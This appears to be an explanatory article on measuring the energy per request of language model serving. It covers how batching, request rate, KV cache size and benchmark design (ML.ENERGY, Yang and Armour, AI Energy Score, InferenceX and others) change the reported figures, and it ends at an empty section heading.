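# Measuring the energy and water use of language model serving: request rate, full batches and the limits of peak-efficiency figures

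## What does it mean to measure the energy of one request to a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Most people use a model over a network. They send a prompt to a computer in a data centre, and the computer sends back an answer. A request is one prompt and its answer. The computer does most of the work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and use a lot of electricity.

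Researchers and companies have been estimating for several years how much electricity one request uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant, and lists earlier estimates for chatbots that range from about 0.3 to almost 7 watt-hours. People use such figures to compare models and to calculate carbon emissions and water use. The energy per request depends on the system and on how many requests it handles at once, just as a bus's fuel use per passenger depends on the bus and on how many people are aboard.

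### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, measured in joules or watt-hours. A device that draws one watt for one second uses one joule, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the Gemini figure comes to 864 joules. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) tested a 12-billion-parameter model on a low-power computer board. One answer used 943 joules, or 0.262 watt-hours, so a 50 watt-hour battery would run out after about 190 such answers.

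Power and energy are easy to mix up because GPU sensors usually show watts, which measure power. A GPU that draws 700 watts could be using very little energy per request or a great deal, depending on how long it runs and how many requests it finishes in that time.

### The life of a request

A serving engine is the software that accepts requests, groups them and runs the model on the hardware. Many energy studies use vLLM, an open-source engine that Kwon, Li and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023). Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through the engine's code.

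When the request arrives, the engine splits the prompt into tokens, records the time and puts the request in a waiting queue. The engine works in steps, and in each one it picks the requests to run, passes them through the model once and adds the resulting token to each answer in progress.

A request begins with prefill, in which the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the GPU can process them in parallel, and unless the prompt is short, the limit is usually how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. (The engine may split a very long prompt over several steps.) Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. Decode produces the rest, one token per step, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A decode step for a single request involves little arithmetic, but the GPU must still fetch all the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training,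 from its memory, so it spends most of the step moving data.

The model also needs to refer back to every earlier token. To avoid recomputing the intermediate results for those tokens at each step, the engine stores them in the KV cache, named for the "key" and "value" vectors it holds. The cache grows with every token. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Kwon and colleagues calculated that it takes 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one request of 2,048 tokens. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the weights of such a model took about 65% and the cache could have close to 30%, enough for about seven requests of that length. The request ends when the model emits a special end token, or when the answer reaches a length limit or a stop phrase. The engine then returns the last of the text and frees that request's part of the cache.

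Decoding one request alone wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Each step has to read the model's weights from memory anyway, so the engine processes a group of requests together, called a batch, using the same read for all of them. A simple engine runs a batch until its longest answer is finished, while new requests wait. With continuous batching, the engine updates the batch at every step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones if there is memory for them. A request may therefore share the machine with dozens of others, which change as it runs.

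### Rates, requests in flight and batch size

The offered request rate is the number of requests users send to the server per second, and the completed request rate is the number the server finishes per second. If the server keeps up, the two rates are about equal over any reasonable period. If users send 20 requests a second to a server that can finish 15, the queue grows by five every second, and after a minute 300 requests are waiting.

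Requests in flight are those that users have sent and the server has not yet finished, including those in the queue. Batch size is the number of requests that the model processes together in one step, so on an overloaded server it can stay constant while the number in flight grows. Some papers instead use "batch size" for the maximum that the operator has configured, which a server with few requests never reaches.

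Saturation is the load at which batch size or throughput (requests or tokens finished per second) can rise no further, because the cache is full, the arithmetic units are busy or a configured maximum has been reached. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a server with two GPUs came close to saturation. Doubling the offered rate from 8 to 16 requests a second raised its output only from 1,449 to 1,494 tokens a second. Many services deliberately run below saturation because larger batches make each step slower. They set a latency limit, which is the longest delay they accept before the first token or between tokens.

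### Why no meter can read one request

A GPU's power sensor gives one reading for the whole board. Even a finer sensor could not separate the energy used by each request, because the GPU processes requests together. In vLLM, as Gordic describes it, the engine joins all the sequences in the batch end to end and passes them through the model as one. If the GPU fetches the weights once for twenty requests, no physical fact determines how to divide that energy among them. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that in any realistic serving system, the energy of a request depends on all the other requests being processed at the time.

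The energy assigned to a request depends heavily on whether it runs alone or in a batch. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), whose group also produced *Where Does the Energy Go?*, took groups of eight requests and ran every possible subset of each group through vLLM, 255 runs per group, while recording the GPU's power. After subtracting the GPU's idle power, they found that the eight requests used an average of 2,545 joules when run together under continuous batching and 8,286 joules when run one at a time. The average request therefore used 318 joules in the batch and 1,036 joules alone.

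The *JouleShare* experiment divided the 2,545 joules among the eight dissimilar requests using the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory for dividing a shared total. It assigns each request the energy it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the group could have formed. Suppose request A alone would use 100 joules, request B alone 60, and the two together 120. A adds 100 joules if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 80. B adds 60 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 40. The two shares add up to the 120 joules that the meter recorded.

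A more common rule, which needs less computation, splits the energy by token count. Compared with the Shapley value, it assigned roughly a quarter of each batch's energy to the wrong requests. The worst case was a request with a prompt of 8,254 tokens, which was assigned 2,858 joules by the token rule under continuous batching and 980 by the Shapley value. The token rule counts prompt and output tokens equally, but prompt tokens use less energy each because they are processed in parallel, while output tokens are generated one at a time. Calling these assignments wrong assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard, and it is a convention about fairness, though a well-argued one.

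Most studies avoid the problem by reporting average energy per request, which is the energy used over a period divided by the number of requests completed in it. This average is enough to estimate the footprint of a service, but it doesn't give the energy of any particular request, and it changes with the mix of requests and the number sharing the machine.

### Energy per token and energy per request

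Many papers divide energy by output tokens instead of requests. Energy per token measures how efficiently a machine turns electricity into text. Converting it to energy per request also requires the length of the answer, which varies enormously.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Qwen 3 32B, on one GPU with two kinds of task. In ordinary conversation, the model generated an average of 627 tokens per answer at 0.151 joules per token, or 95 joules per answer. On hard problems, where it reasons at length before answering, it generated 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules each, or 2,192 joules per answer. The energy per token doubled, and the energy per answer rose 23-fold. Energy per token rose partly because long answers fill the KV cache, which reduced the largest batch they tested from 512 requests to 128.

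The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe the energy of a batch as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the answer:

$$E(N) = E_{\text{fixed}} + N \times E_{\text{step}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of output tokens per request, $E_{\text{fixed}}$ covers prefill and setup, and $E_{\text{step}}$ is the energy the whole batch uses for one more decode step. With $B$ requests in the batch, energy per request is $E(N)/B$ and energy per token is $E(N)/(B \times N)$. In one test, a small model processed 16 requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Increasing the answer length from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, but raised the batch total from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, or from about 74 to 371 joules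 per request. A straight line through those two totals puts the fixed part near 1,100 joules and each step at about 9.4. At 10 tokens, nearly all the energy went into reading the prompts and getting started. Longer answers spread that energy over more tokens, so a model that gives needlessly long answers can look efficient per token.

### A serving benchmark in its simplest form

A serving benchmark needs a set of requests, an arrival pattern, a server and a meter. The requests are often real conversations from a public collection. The arrival pattern determines whether they are sent all at once, at fixed intervals, or at random times with a given average rate, as visitors arrive at a website. A program sends the requests on that schedule and records the delays, while the meter records energy. The meter may be the GPU's energy counter, a sensor for the whole server or a device at the wall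 socket. The experimenter then divides the energy by the number of requests or tokens completed.

Arrival timing looks like a detail of the test rig, but it can change the result several times over. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, sent 10,000 requests at a time to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Energy per request was 0.0096 watt-hours with random delays between requests and as low as 0.0011 with a steady gap of half a second, on the same server software. (The 100-fold saving that they headline also includes a switch away from simpler software that handled requests one after another.)

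Anyone who reports the energy of a request should also report the operating point, meaning the load, hardware, software settings and request lengths used in the measurement. A real service passes through many operating points in a day. Load-weighted energy accounts for this by dividing the total energy used over a realistic period of varying load by all the work done in that period. The total includes quiet hours, because a GPU with a model loaded still draws power between requests. This state, in which a GPU has a program loaded and draws raised power but does almost no work, is called execution-idle. Delavande and colleagues report that their GPU draws around 120 watts even with nothing running.

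The result also needs a measurement boundary, which specifies the equipment and the period of time whose energy counts. A narrow boundary includes only the GPUs while they are working. A wide one, like the one Elsworth and colleagues used for Gemini, adds the processors and memory around them, the idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the building's overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for that overhead. ENERGY STAR's *Data Center Metrics Task Force Recommendations V2* defines it as the total energy of the data centre divided by the energy of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overheads add a tenth to the energy the computing equipment uses.

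Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is a similar ratio for water. RiT Tech's *ISO/IEC 30134-9:2022*, a vendor's page on the international standard, defines it as the litres of water a data centre uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy over a year. WUE leaves out the water that power stations consume off-site to generate the data centre's electricity.

### The same machine, several answers

Even for a fixed model on a fixed machine, the energy per token varies with load. In the two-GPU test by Luo and colleagues, the whole server drew 1,185 watts at one request per second and 1,375 watts at sixteen. Power rose by 16%, but the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per second, so the energy per token fell from 2.955 joules to 0.920. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared running one request at a time with running a full load on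 a larger server with eight GPUs. Across seven model configurations and two sets of test questions, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average when requests ran one at a time, with ratios ranging from 2.9 to 18.5.

The meters were read correctly in all of these tests, but the results span a wide range. Anyone estimating the energy of a request on an actual service has to choose a figure from that range, and the right choice depends on how busy the servers are from hour to hour, which can't be determined from a figure in joules.

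## Why does a request use less energy when more requests arrive?

Over any steady period, energy per request is the server's average power divided by the rate at which it completes requests:

$$E = \frac{P}{R}$$

Dividing a server's power $P$, in watts, by its rate of completed requests $R$, in requests per second, gives the energy per request in joules. This holds for every server by definition. Energy per request falls as traffic increases because power rises proportionally less than the rate of completed requests.

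As a first approximation, suppose that power has a fixed part $F$ and a part that grows in proportion to the rate, at $a$ joules per request:

$$P = F + aR \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad E = \frac{F}{R} + a$$

If $F$ is 600 watts and $a$ is 100 joules, a server handling one request a second draws 700 watts and uses 700 joules per request. At 10 requests a second it draws 1,600 watts, or 160 joules per request, and at 50 it draws 5,600 watts, or 112 joules per request. Most of the saving is reached by 10 requests a second, and the energy per request never falls below 100 joules at any request rate.

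In this example, one more request always adds 100 joules, even when the average is 700 joules per request. The average is the right figure for dividing up the whole electricity bill, but the server would save only 100 joules if one fewer request arrived.

### One read of the weights serves the whole batch

Part of the fixed power is what Chung and colleagues call static power, which a GPU draws whatever it is doing. The GPU also draws dynamic power, which depends on how heavily it uses its arithmetic and memory circuits. But during decode, much of the dynamic power is the same for one request as for many, because the GPU reads the model's weights once per step for all requests in the batch.

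A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each has 54 gigabytes of weights. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU that many energy studies use, can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it takes about 16 milliseconds to read the weights once. In that time it generates one token for each request in the batch, so a batch of 32 requests yields 32 tokens, compared with one token for a single request.

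A request running alone can therefore get at most 62 tokens a second from this GPU, however fast the arithmetic is. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) does the same calculation for a phone, dividing memory speed by the size of the weights. An 8-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, on memory that delivers 77 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 19 tokens a second, and current flagship phones run at about that speed.

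The estimate also holds up reasonably well on servers. Luo and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter on a pair of GPUs and got about 48 tokens a second for a single request, which implies that the pair was reading some 2.6 terabytes of weights a second. Lowering each GPU's power limit from 600 to 400 watts did not slow it down, as one would expect if the GPUs were mostly waiting for memory. (At 300 watts the speed fell to about a third.)

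In *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether requests in a batch share one read of the model's weights. They used a profiler to count the bytes a GPU read from memory during one decode step, for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests. If the requests share one read of the weights and each reads only its own KV cache, the bytes read per token should equal the size of the weights divided by the batch size, plus the size of one request's cache. The measured reads differed from that sum by less than 0.2% on average.

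### The energy of one decode step

The same reasoning gives an equation for energy per token at batch size $B$:

$$e(B) = \frac{E_w + P_s\,T + B\,e_r}{B}$$

$E_w$ is the energy of reading the weights once. $P_s$ is the power that the GPU draws regardless of how much data it moves, and $T$ is the duration of the step. $e_r$ is the extra energy for each request, mainly for reading its KV cache. Only the last term grows in proportion to the batch size.

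Niu and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to power measurements on an NVIDIA GH200, a relative of the H100. Reading weights took about 0.12 joules per gigabyte and reading the KV cache about 0.18. The power term was about 140 watts, with a small constant added per token. These values were nearly the same for all three models. The researchers then used the same coefficients to predict the energy of 374 further runs on this GPU and a newer one. The average prediction for every test condition was within 3.73% of the measurement. On the newer GPU, leaving out either the bytes or the time raised the largest errors to between 11% and 35%. The equation takes the measured step time as an input, so it explains where the energy goes but doesn't predict how fast a server will run.

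The table below shows the 27-billion-parameter example with the GH200 values, assuming each request has half a gigabyte of KV cache and the memory always delivers its full 3.35 terabytes a second. The coefficients come from smaller models on a different chip, so the results are only an illustration.

| Batch size | Step time | Energy per step | GPU power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
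| 1 | 16.3 ms | 8.9 J | 545 W | 8.9 J |
| 8 | 17.3 ms | 9.7 J | 561 W | 1.2 J |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 12.6 J | 603 W | 0.39 J |

A step for 32 requests takes 42% more energy than a step for one but produces 32 times as many tokens. The saving per token shrinks when the batch is already large or the caches are long. In tests by Niu and colleagues, roughly doubling batches of 6 or 12 cut energy per token by 33% to 47%.

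The weight term assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A larger batch tends to need more of the experts, so the GPU has to read more weights. Niu and colleagues did not test such models, and they warn that dividing the weights in use by the batch size would be wrong for these models.

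The time term covers only the GPU, so it omits the server's processors and fans. It also does not separate working time from waiting time. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that in tests with answers of about 1,000 tokens, the GPU was running a program less than half the time when the host processor launched each small GPU program separately. Such delays make a real step take longer than reading the weights.

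The per-request term omits prefill and the growth of the KV cache, which matters for long answers. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model in batches of 16 and found that energy per token rose from 0.34 joules with 128-token answers to 1.6 joules with 8,192-token answers.

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

Work is memory-bound when the speed of moving data limits it, and compute-bound when the speed of arithmetic does. A GPU can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. *EfficientRollout* (2026) writes this standard approximation, known as the roofline model, as

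$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{compute rate}}\right)$$

Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 54 billion operations for the example model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at this precision. (The advertised figure is twice as high, but it applies only when half the weights are zero and the GPU can skip them.) The arithmetic for one token therefore takes about 0.05 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 16. For 32 tokens the arithmetic takes 1.7 milliseconds, which still fits easily within the reading time. The two times become equal at about 300 tokens per step. Beyond that, each extra request lengthens the step by the time its own arithmetic takes, so sharing the weight reads among more requests gains little. Many servers run out of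 memory for KV caches before they reach that point.

The measured turning point is in the same region. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) timed steps that decoded different numbers of tokens at once. Step time stayed nearly flat up to about 128 tokens on an A100, the generation before the H100, and up to about 256 on the newer H200 and B200. Beyond that, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The paper's method decodes several tokens of one answer together, and these share a KV cache, so separate requests would probably reach the turning point at fewer tokens.

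Prefill gains less from batching because a prompt is already a batch of tokens. When the example model processes a 1,000-token prompt, the GPU uses each weight it fetches for all 1,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes about 55 milliseconds and fetching the weights takes 16, so prefill is compute-bound even for a single request. Adding a second prompt of the same length doubles the arithmetic and saves almost nothing. The difference between prefill and decode also shows in the power draw. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports GPU power at 80–90% of its rated maximum during prefill and 40–60% during decode.

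Two groups measured prefill and decode separately. Delavande and colleagues found that for an 8-billion-parameter model, prefill energy per token processed stayed constant as the batch grew, while decode energy fell and then levelled off at a batch of about four. This early plateau comes from a basic setup that used four bytes per parameter and padded every prompt to the length of the longest. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that above 128 prompt tokens, prefill energy rose with prompt length at the same rate for every batch size.

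Small models with short prompts are an exception, because one prompt doesn't use all of the GPU's computing capacity. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a 1-billion-parameter model on an H100 with 512-token prompts. Processing four prompts together took 29 milliseconds, compared with 25 for one, and the GPU processed 220 prompt tokens per joule, up from 85.

How much energy a service saves by batching therefore depends on the relative lengths of its prompts and answers. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared batches of 16 with single requests on an H200, using the same small model. With 10-token answers, batching cut energy per token by a factor of 6.31 when prompts had 512 tokens, but only 1.17 when they had about 4,000. With 512-token answers, the factors were 11.2 and 3.7. Batching thus saves a much smaller share of the energy for a service that condenses long documents into a sentence than for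 one that gives long answers to short questions.

### From request rate to batch size

The operator of a live service can cap the batch size but can't set it from moment to moment, since it depends on when users send their requests. Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, connects the two:

$$N = R \times L$$

By Little's law, $N = RL$, where $N$ is the average number of requests in flight, $R$ is the rate at which requests are completed and $L$ is the average time a request spends in the system. If a server completes 10 requests a second and each takes 5 seconds, 50 are in flight on average. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals if the system is stable. When there is no queue, $N$ is close to the batch size.

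There is also a feedback. A larger batch makes each step slower, so requests stay longer and overlap with more of the others. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, describe the time per request as a fixed part $C_1$ plus a part $C_2$ for each request in the batch. Substituting $R \times L$ for the batch size gives

$$L = C_1 + R\,L\,C_2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad L = \frac{C_1}{1 - R\,C_2}$$

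The time per request rises slowly at first and then steeply as $R$ approaches $1/C_2$. Kong and colleagues tested this on vLLM servers with 16 combinations of prompt and answer length, raising the rate from one request at a time to just below saturation. The rescaled measurements for dense models fell on a single curve. Mixture-of-experts models were faster at low load than the formula predicts. The formula does not apply at saturation, where the engine starts interrupting requests and delays become erratic.

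For the example model with 300-token answers, ignoring prefill, $C_1$ is about 4.8 seconds and $C_2$ about 0.045. At one request a second, an answer takes 5.1 seconds, about five requests share each step, and the decode-step equation gives 554 joules per answer. At five requests a second, an answer takes 23% longer, or 6.2 seconds, but the batch grows to 31 and the energy per answer falls by 78% to 120 joules.

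GPU power in this example rises only from 554 to 602 watts. A straight line through the two points has a fixed part of 542 watts and adds 12 joules per request, so the step equation reproduces the rate formula. The step equation also shows that most of the fixed part, about 400 watts, goes into reading the same weights some 60 times a second rather than into idle power. The GPU reads the weights at this rate whenever at least one request is in progress.

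At much lower rates, the server sometimes has no requests to process. The reading stops, power drops to the execution-idle level, and the 542 watts no longer apply. In this example, an answer generated alone would use about 2,700 joules, plus any idle energy assigned to it.

### Where the simple model fails

Real power levels off as the batch grows, rather than rising in a straight line. *GPU-to-Grid* (Liang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) fits S-shaped curves in the logarithm of batch size to measurements from H100 servers, and *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a curve for a single H100. That curve rises from about 300 watts with one request in the batch to nearly 600 with 128. (The table above has 545 watts for one request because it assumes that the memory never pauses.) On this curve, going from 1 to 16 requests adds about 9 watts per request, and going from 64 to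 128 adds only 0.4. A straight line drawn from a quiet server's readings would therefore badly overestimate the power of a busy one. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) also reports that the power of a whole server levels off as simultaneous requests increase. Dividing measured power by the completed rate is still correct in all these cases, but $F$ and $a$ can't be treated as constants.

Step time can also jump. In one test by Niu and colleagues, with 12 requests in the batch, energy per token rose from 0.32 to 0.61 joules when the average history went from 6,144 to 10,240 tokens. The next 4,096 tokens added only 0.03 joules, so the longer cache cannot explain the first increase. The likely cause is a software setting that appears to have switched the engine to a slower way of launching work on the GPU once a request passed 8,192 tokens. A formula in which the time and energy for each request vary smoothly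 would not predict this jump, and a different version of the engine might not produce it.

Finally, the example assumed that every answer has 300 tokens, but real answers vary widely in length. In a test with a fixed set of questions, the short answers finish first, so the long ones run in smaller and smaller batches. Yang and Armour found that tokens late in long answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. Longer caches and smaller batches both contribute. On a live service, new requests can replace the finished ones if enough are arriving.

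The equation still works for a shrinking batch if $B$ is the average number of requests that the GPU processed per step. Niu and colleagues let requests leave a batch in four groups. For one of their models, the largest prediction error was 0.4% with this average and 9.8% with the batch size at the start of the run.

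## At what load do energy benchmarks measure, and how do they count?

Energy per request depends on how many requests share the GPU, so a benchmark's result depends on the load its designers chose. They set that load mainly by deciding how the test program sends requests.

### How the requests arrive

The simplest way to load the server is to send all the requests at once. The server begins with a long queue, works at full speed until the queue is empty, and then finishes the answers still in progress. Benchmark designers often call this the offline scenario, because it resembles a job such as summarising an archive overnight.

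Another rule keeps a fixed number of requests in flight. The program might send 16 requests, then another each time it receives a reply. By Little's law, the request rate is 16 divided by the time per answer. If answers take 4 seconds, the program sends 4 requests a second. If the server slows down and they take 8 seconds, it sends only 2. The queue can't hold more than 16 requests, so the program can keep a server fully busy but can't overload it. A server that answers twice as fast also receives twice as many requests, so servers of different speeds get different amounts of traffic.

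With timed arrivals, the program sends requests on a schedule without waiting for replies. The users of a public service behave much like this as a group, because they send questions without knowing how many other people are waiting. If requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, the delays keep growing. In the earlier example, where the server received 20 requests a second and could finish 15, a request that arrived after one minute would wait 20 seconds for its turn, and one that arrived after ten minutes would wait 200 seconds.

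Timed arrivals can also leave the server idle between requests. A program that keeps one request in flight sends the next as soon as it receives the previous answer, so the GPU is always working. It therefore doesn't reproduce the idle time of a quiet service, even though the batch size is one in both.

The request schedule may be regular, random or a replay of a recorded trace. Random schedules usually follow a Poisson process, in which each request arrives independently of the others. If a request arrives exactly every 3 seconds and takes 2.5 seconds to answer, no two requests share the GPU. If requests arrive at random at the same average rate, 57% are still running when the next one arrives. A replayed trace adds the bursts and lulls of a real service, and the difference between daytime and nighttime traffic if the recording is long enough.

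### Measuring with a full batch

ML.ENERGY, the benchmark that Chung and colleagues run at the University of Michigan, measures servers that are always full. For each test, the researchers choose a model, a set of prompts, a number of GPUs and the largest batch that vLLM may form. They send all the prompts at once and record the GPUs' energy. They then pick out the steady state, which is the period when the batch is at its configured maximum, and calculate

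$$E_{\text{request}} = \frac{E_{\text{steady}}}{T_{\text{steady}}} \times \bar{T}$$

$E_{\text{steady}}$ is the energy used in the steady state, $T_{\text{steady}}$ is the number of output tokens generated during it, and $\bar{T}$ is the average number of output tokens per answer across all prompts. The earlier figures for Qwen 3 32B came from this formula. New requests join the batch throughout the steady state, and the formula spreads the energy of reading their prompts over the output tokens.

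The steady-state measurement excludes the ramp-up, while the batch is filling, and the drain-out, when the queue is empty and the batch shrinks. It also excludes quiet periods, because requests are always waiting during the steady state. The researchers want the result to represent a well-used server in long-term operation. A benchmark has a limited number of prompts, so filling and emptying the batch takes up a much larger share of the test than of a busy server's day. If the researchers counted those periods, the energy per request would depend on how many prompts they sent.

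Some studies count the whole run. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) uses measurements from a test that allowed 1,000 requests in flight and a batch of up to 1,024. Energy per request is average GPU power times total time, divided by the number of requests. With only 1,000 requests in flight, the batch could never reach its configured maximum, so the test had no steady state by ML.ENERGY's definition.

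The ML.ENERGY method probably underestimates energy use slightly when the set of prompts is small compared with the batch. The first requests all start together, so their KV caches are still short when the steady state begins, and the last long answers finish after the steady state ends. The measured period therefore contains too many tokens from early in the answers, which use less energy than later ones.

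The ML.ENERGY researchers repeat the test with different maximum batch sizes. A user can enter a latency limit and get the configuration that uses the least energy within it. Version 3.0 of the benchmark came out in February 2026 and added reasoning tasks and NVIDIA's B200 GPU, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026). The accompanying study by Chung and colleagues covers 46 models in 1,858 configurations. Many of its comparisons between models use each model's lowest-energy configuration, which usually has a large batch.

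Yang and Armour, at the University of Oxford, also measure full servers, but they keep a fixed number of requests in flight, 1.5 times the number that the server will process together. On a server that admits 256 requests, the test program keeps 384 in flight, so 128 are always waiting to replace those that finish. They use the server's token counts to find when it was active, and discard the first 10% and the last 15% of that time.

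Fixed cuts are easier to apply than ML.ENERGY's definition, and they work even if memory runs out before the batch reaches its configured maximum. But they can miss part of the drain-out. One of the Oxford test sets, LiveCodeBench, has 175 programming problems, which each model attempts once. A server that admits 256 requests can start all 175 immediately if it has enough memory. No requests are then left to replace those that finish, so the batch may shrink long before the last 15% of the run.

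### How long the answers are and what counts as a result

Benchmarks also differ in how they decide when an answer ends. ML.ENERGY reports energy for whole answers partly because some models are wordier than others. In its tests, Mistral Large's answers were 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8×7B's.

Yang and Armour let models stop on their own but capped answers at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the test. When they switched on reasoning, the average share of answers that reached the limit rose from 3% to 17%. A low limit makes the energy per request look smaller because the model stops before it finishes. When the researchers reran four models with limits above 32,000 tokens, the models solved more problems but used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

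The Oxford study therefore also divides energy by the number of correct answers. Among 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of the problems from a mathematics competition, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours. This measure helps someone choose a model for difficult problems, but it doesn't apply to ordinary conversation, which usually has no single correct answer.

### Benchmarks with other loads and meters

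The AI Energy Score, from the AI company Hugging Face, rates models by the GPU energy they use on NVIDIA H100s. Models that use the least energy for a task get the highest ratings, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The test runs one request at a time. Chung and colleagues object that this underuses the GPU and so inflates the energy figures.

Batch size can change the order of models in an energy rating, because it doesn't change all their figures by the same factor. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but Chung and colleagues found that it can use less energy per request when batches are large. This is because Phi-3 Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, which limits its batch size. Batch size also affects which weight format uses less energy. In batches of 8 to 16, models with one-byte weights used more energy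 than two-byte versions in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, but in batches of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons.

*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies the batch size from one upwards. Its software reads sensors for the GPU, processor and memory, and for the whole server where possible. It labels each power reading as prefill or decode and adds up the energy of each phase. The labels are clear when the model processes all the prompts in a batch before generating any answers, but much less clear under continuous batching, where one step can include the prefill of a new request and the decoding of older ones. For this reason, Luo and colleagues did not separate the phases in their measurements.

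MLPerf Power, an industry-backed benchmark, measures the whole system with external precision meters. *TokenPowerBench* describes this equipment as costly and hard for other laboratories to replicate, and notes that the tests typically use a single server and models much smaller than the largest ones. The wider MLPerf inference suite has an offline scenario and a separate server scenario, in which requests arrive over time and the server must meet a latency limit.

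Watt Counts, a public dataset covering 50 language models and 10 types of GPU, includes both scenarios. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) uses it to predict how much power a GPU will draw when running a model that nobody has tested on it. In the server tests, requests arrive at random, on average once a minute (0.017 a second) or once every three seconds (0.33 a second). The paper calls the higher rate "high-load", but the *WattGPU* website labels it medium and equates it to about 20 people chatting at once. Even at this rate, the GPU can easily process requests as fast as they arrive.

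These server tests don't report energy per token. Multiplying average power by the average time between tokens works in the offline scenario but underestimates energy per token on a quiet server, because average power includes the time when the GPU is waiting, while the time between tokens covers only active generation. Suppose that a GPU averages 150 watts and takes 20 milliseconds per token, which gives 3 joules per token. If the server receives one request a minute and each answer has 300 tokens, it generates only 5 tokens a second on average, so each token actually accounts for 30 joules. For server loads, the *WattGPU* website gives energy per hour instead.

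The same data show why researchers need to measure power at light loads. A common shortcut is to assume that a GPU always draws its rated maximum. This assumption had a median error of 4.4% in the offline scenario and 190% in the server scenario.

InferenceX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests current chips and models whenever the hardware or software setup changes. Its simpler tests fix the prompt and answer lengths and vary the number of simultaneous requests. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* also describes AgentX, a test that imitates programs that use a language model to write code. AgentX keeps a fixed number of coding sessions open and replays the pauses from real sessions. A session can split into several parallel tasks, so the number of simultaneous requests varies. The server must generate answers of the recorded length, even if the model would have stopped earlier. When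 all the sessions pause together, the test limits the gap to 10 seconds.

InferenceX reports energy per token in two ways. The measured figure uses readings from the chips during the test. The provisioned figure divides the power set aside for the equipment, including cooling and power delivery, by the rate at which it generates tokens. If a data centre sets aside 2,000 watts for a GPU that draws 700 watts and generates 5,000 tokens a second, the provisioned figure is 0.4 joules per token and the measured one is 0.14. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two are not interchangeable. The provisioned figure is useful for planning how many tokens a site can produce with a limited power supply, but it doesn't measure how much electricity the chips used. SemiAnalysis withholds the measured figure if the sensor data are invalid or it is unclear which parts they cover.

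Most researchers read only the GPU's sensors. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, found 28 studies that used NVIDIA's monitoring library and 15 that used its command-line tool, but only 7 that used Intel's CPU energy counters.

| Benchmark | How requests arrive | Load | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML.ENERGY 3.0 | All at once | Batch at its configured maximum | GPU |
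| Yang and Armour | Fixed number in flight | Full, with requests waiting | GPU |
| AI Energy Score | One at a time | Batch of one | GPU |
| MLPerf Power | All at once or timed | Full, or within a latency limit | Whole system |
| TokenPowerBench | In batches | From one request upwards | GPU, processor and memory; whole server where possible |
| Watt Counts | All at once or random | Full, or 0.017 and 0.33 requests a second | GPU |
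| InferenceX | Fixed number of requests or sessions | Several levels | Chips, or the site's provisioned power |

### Dividing shared energy among requests

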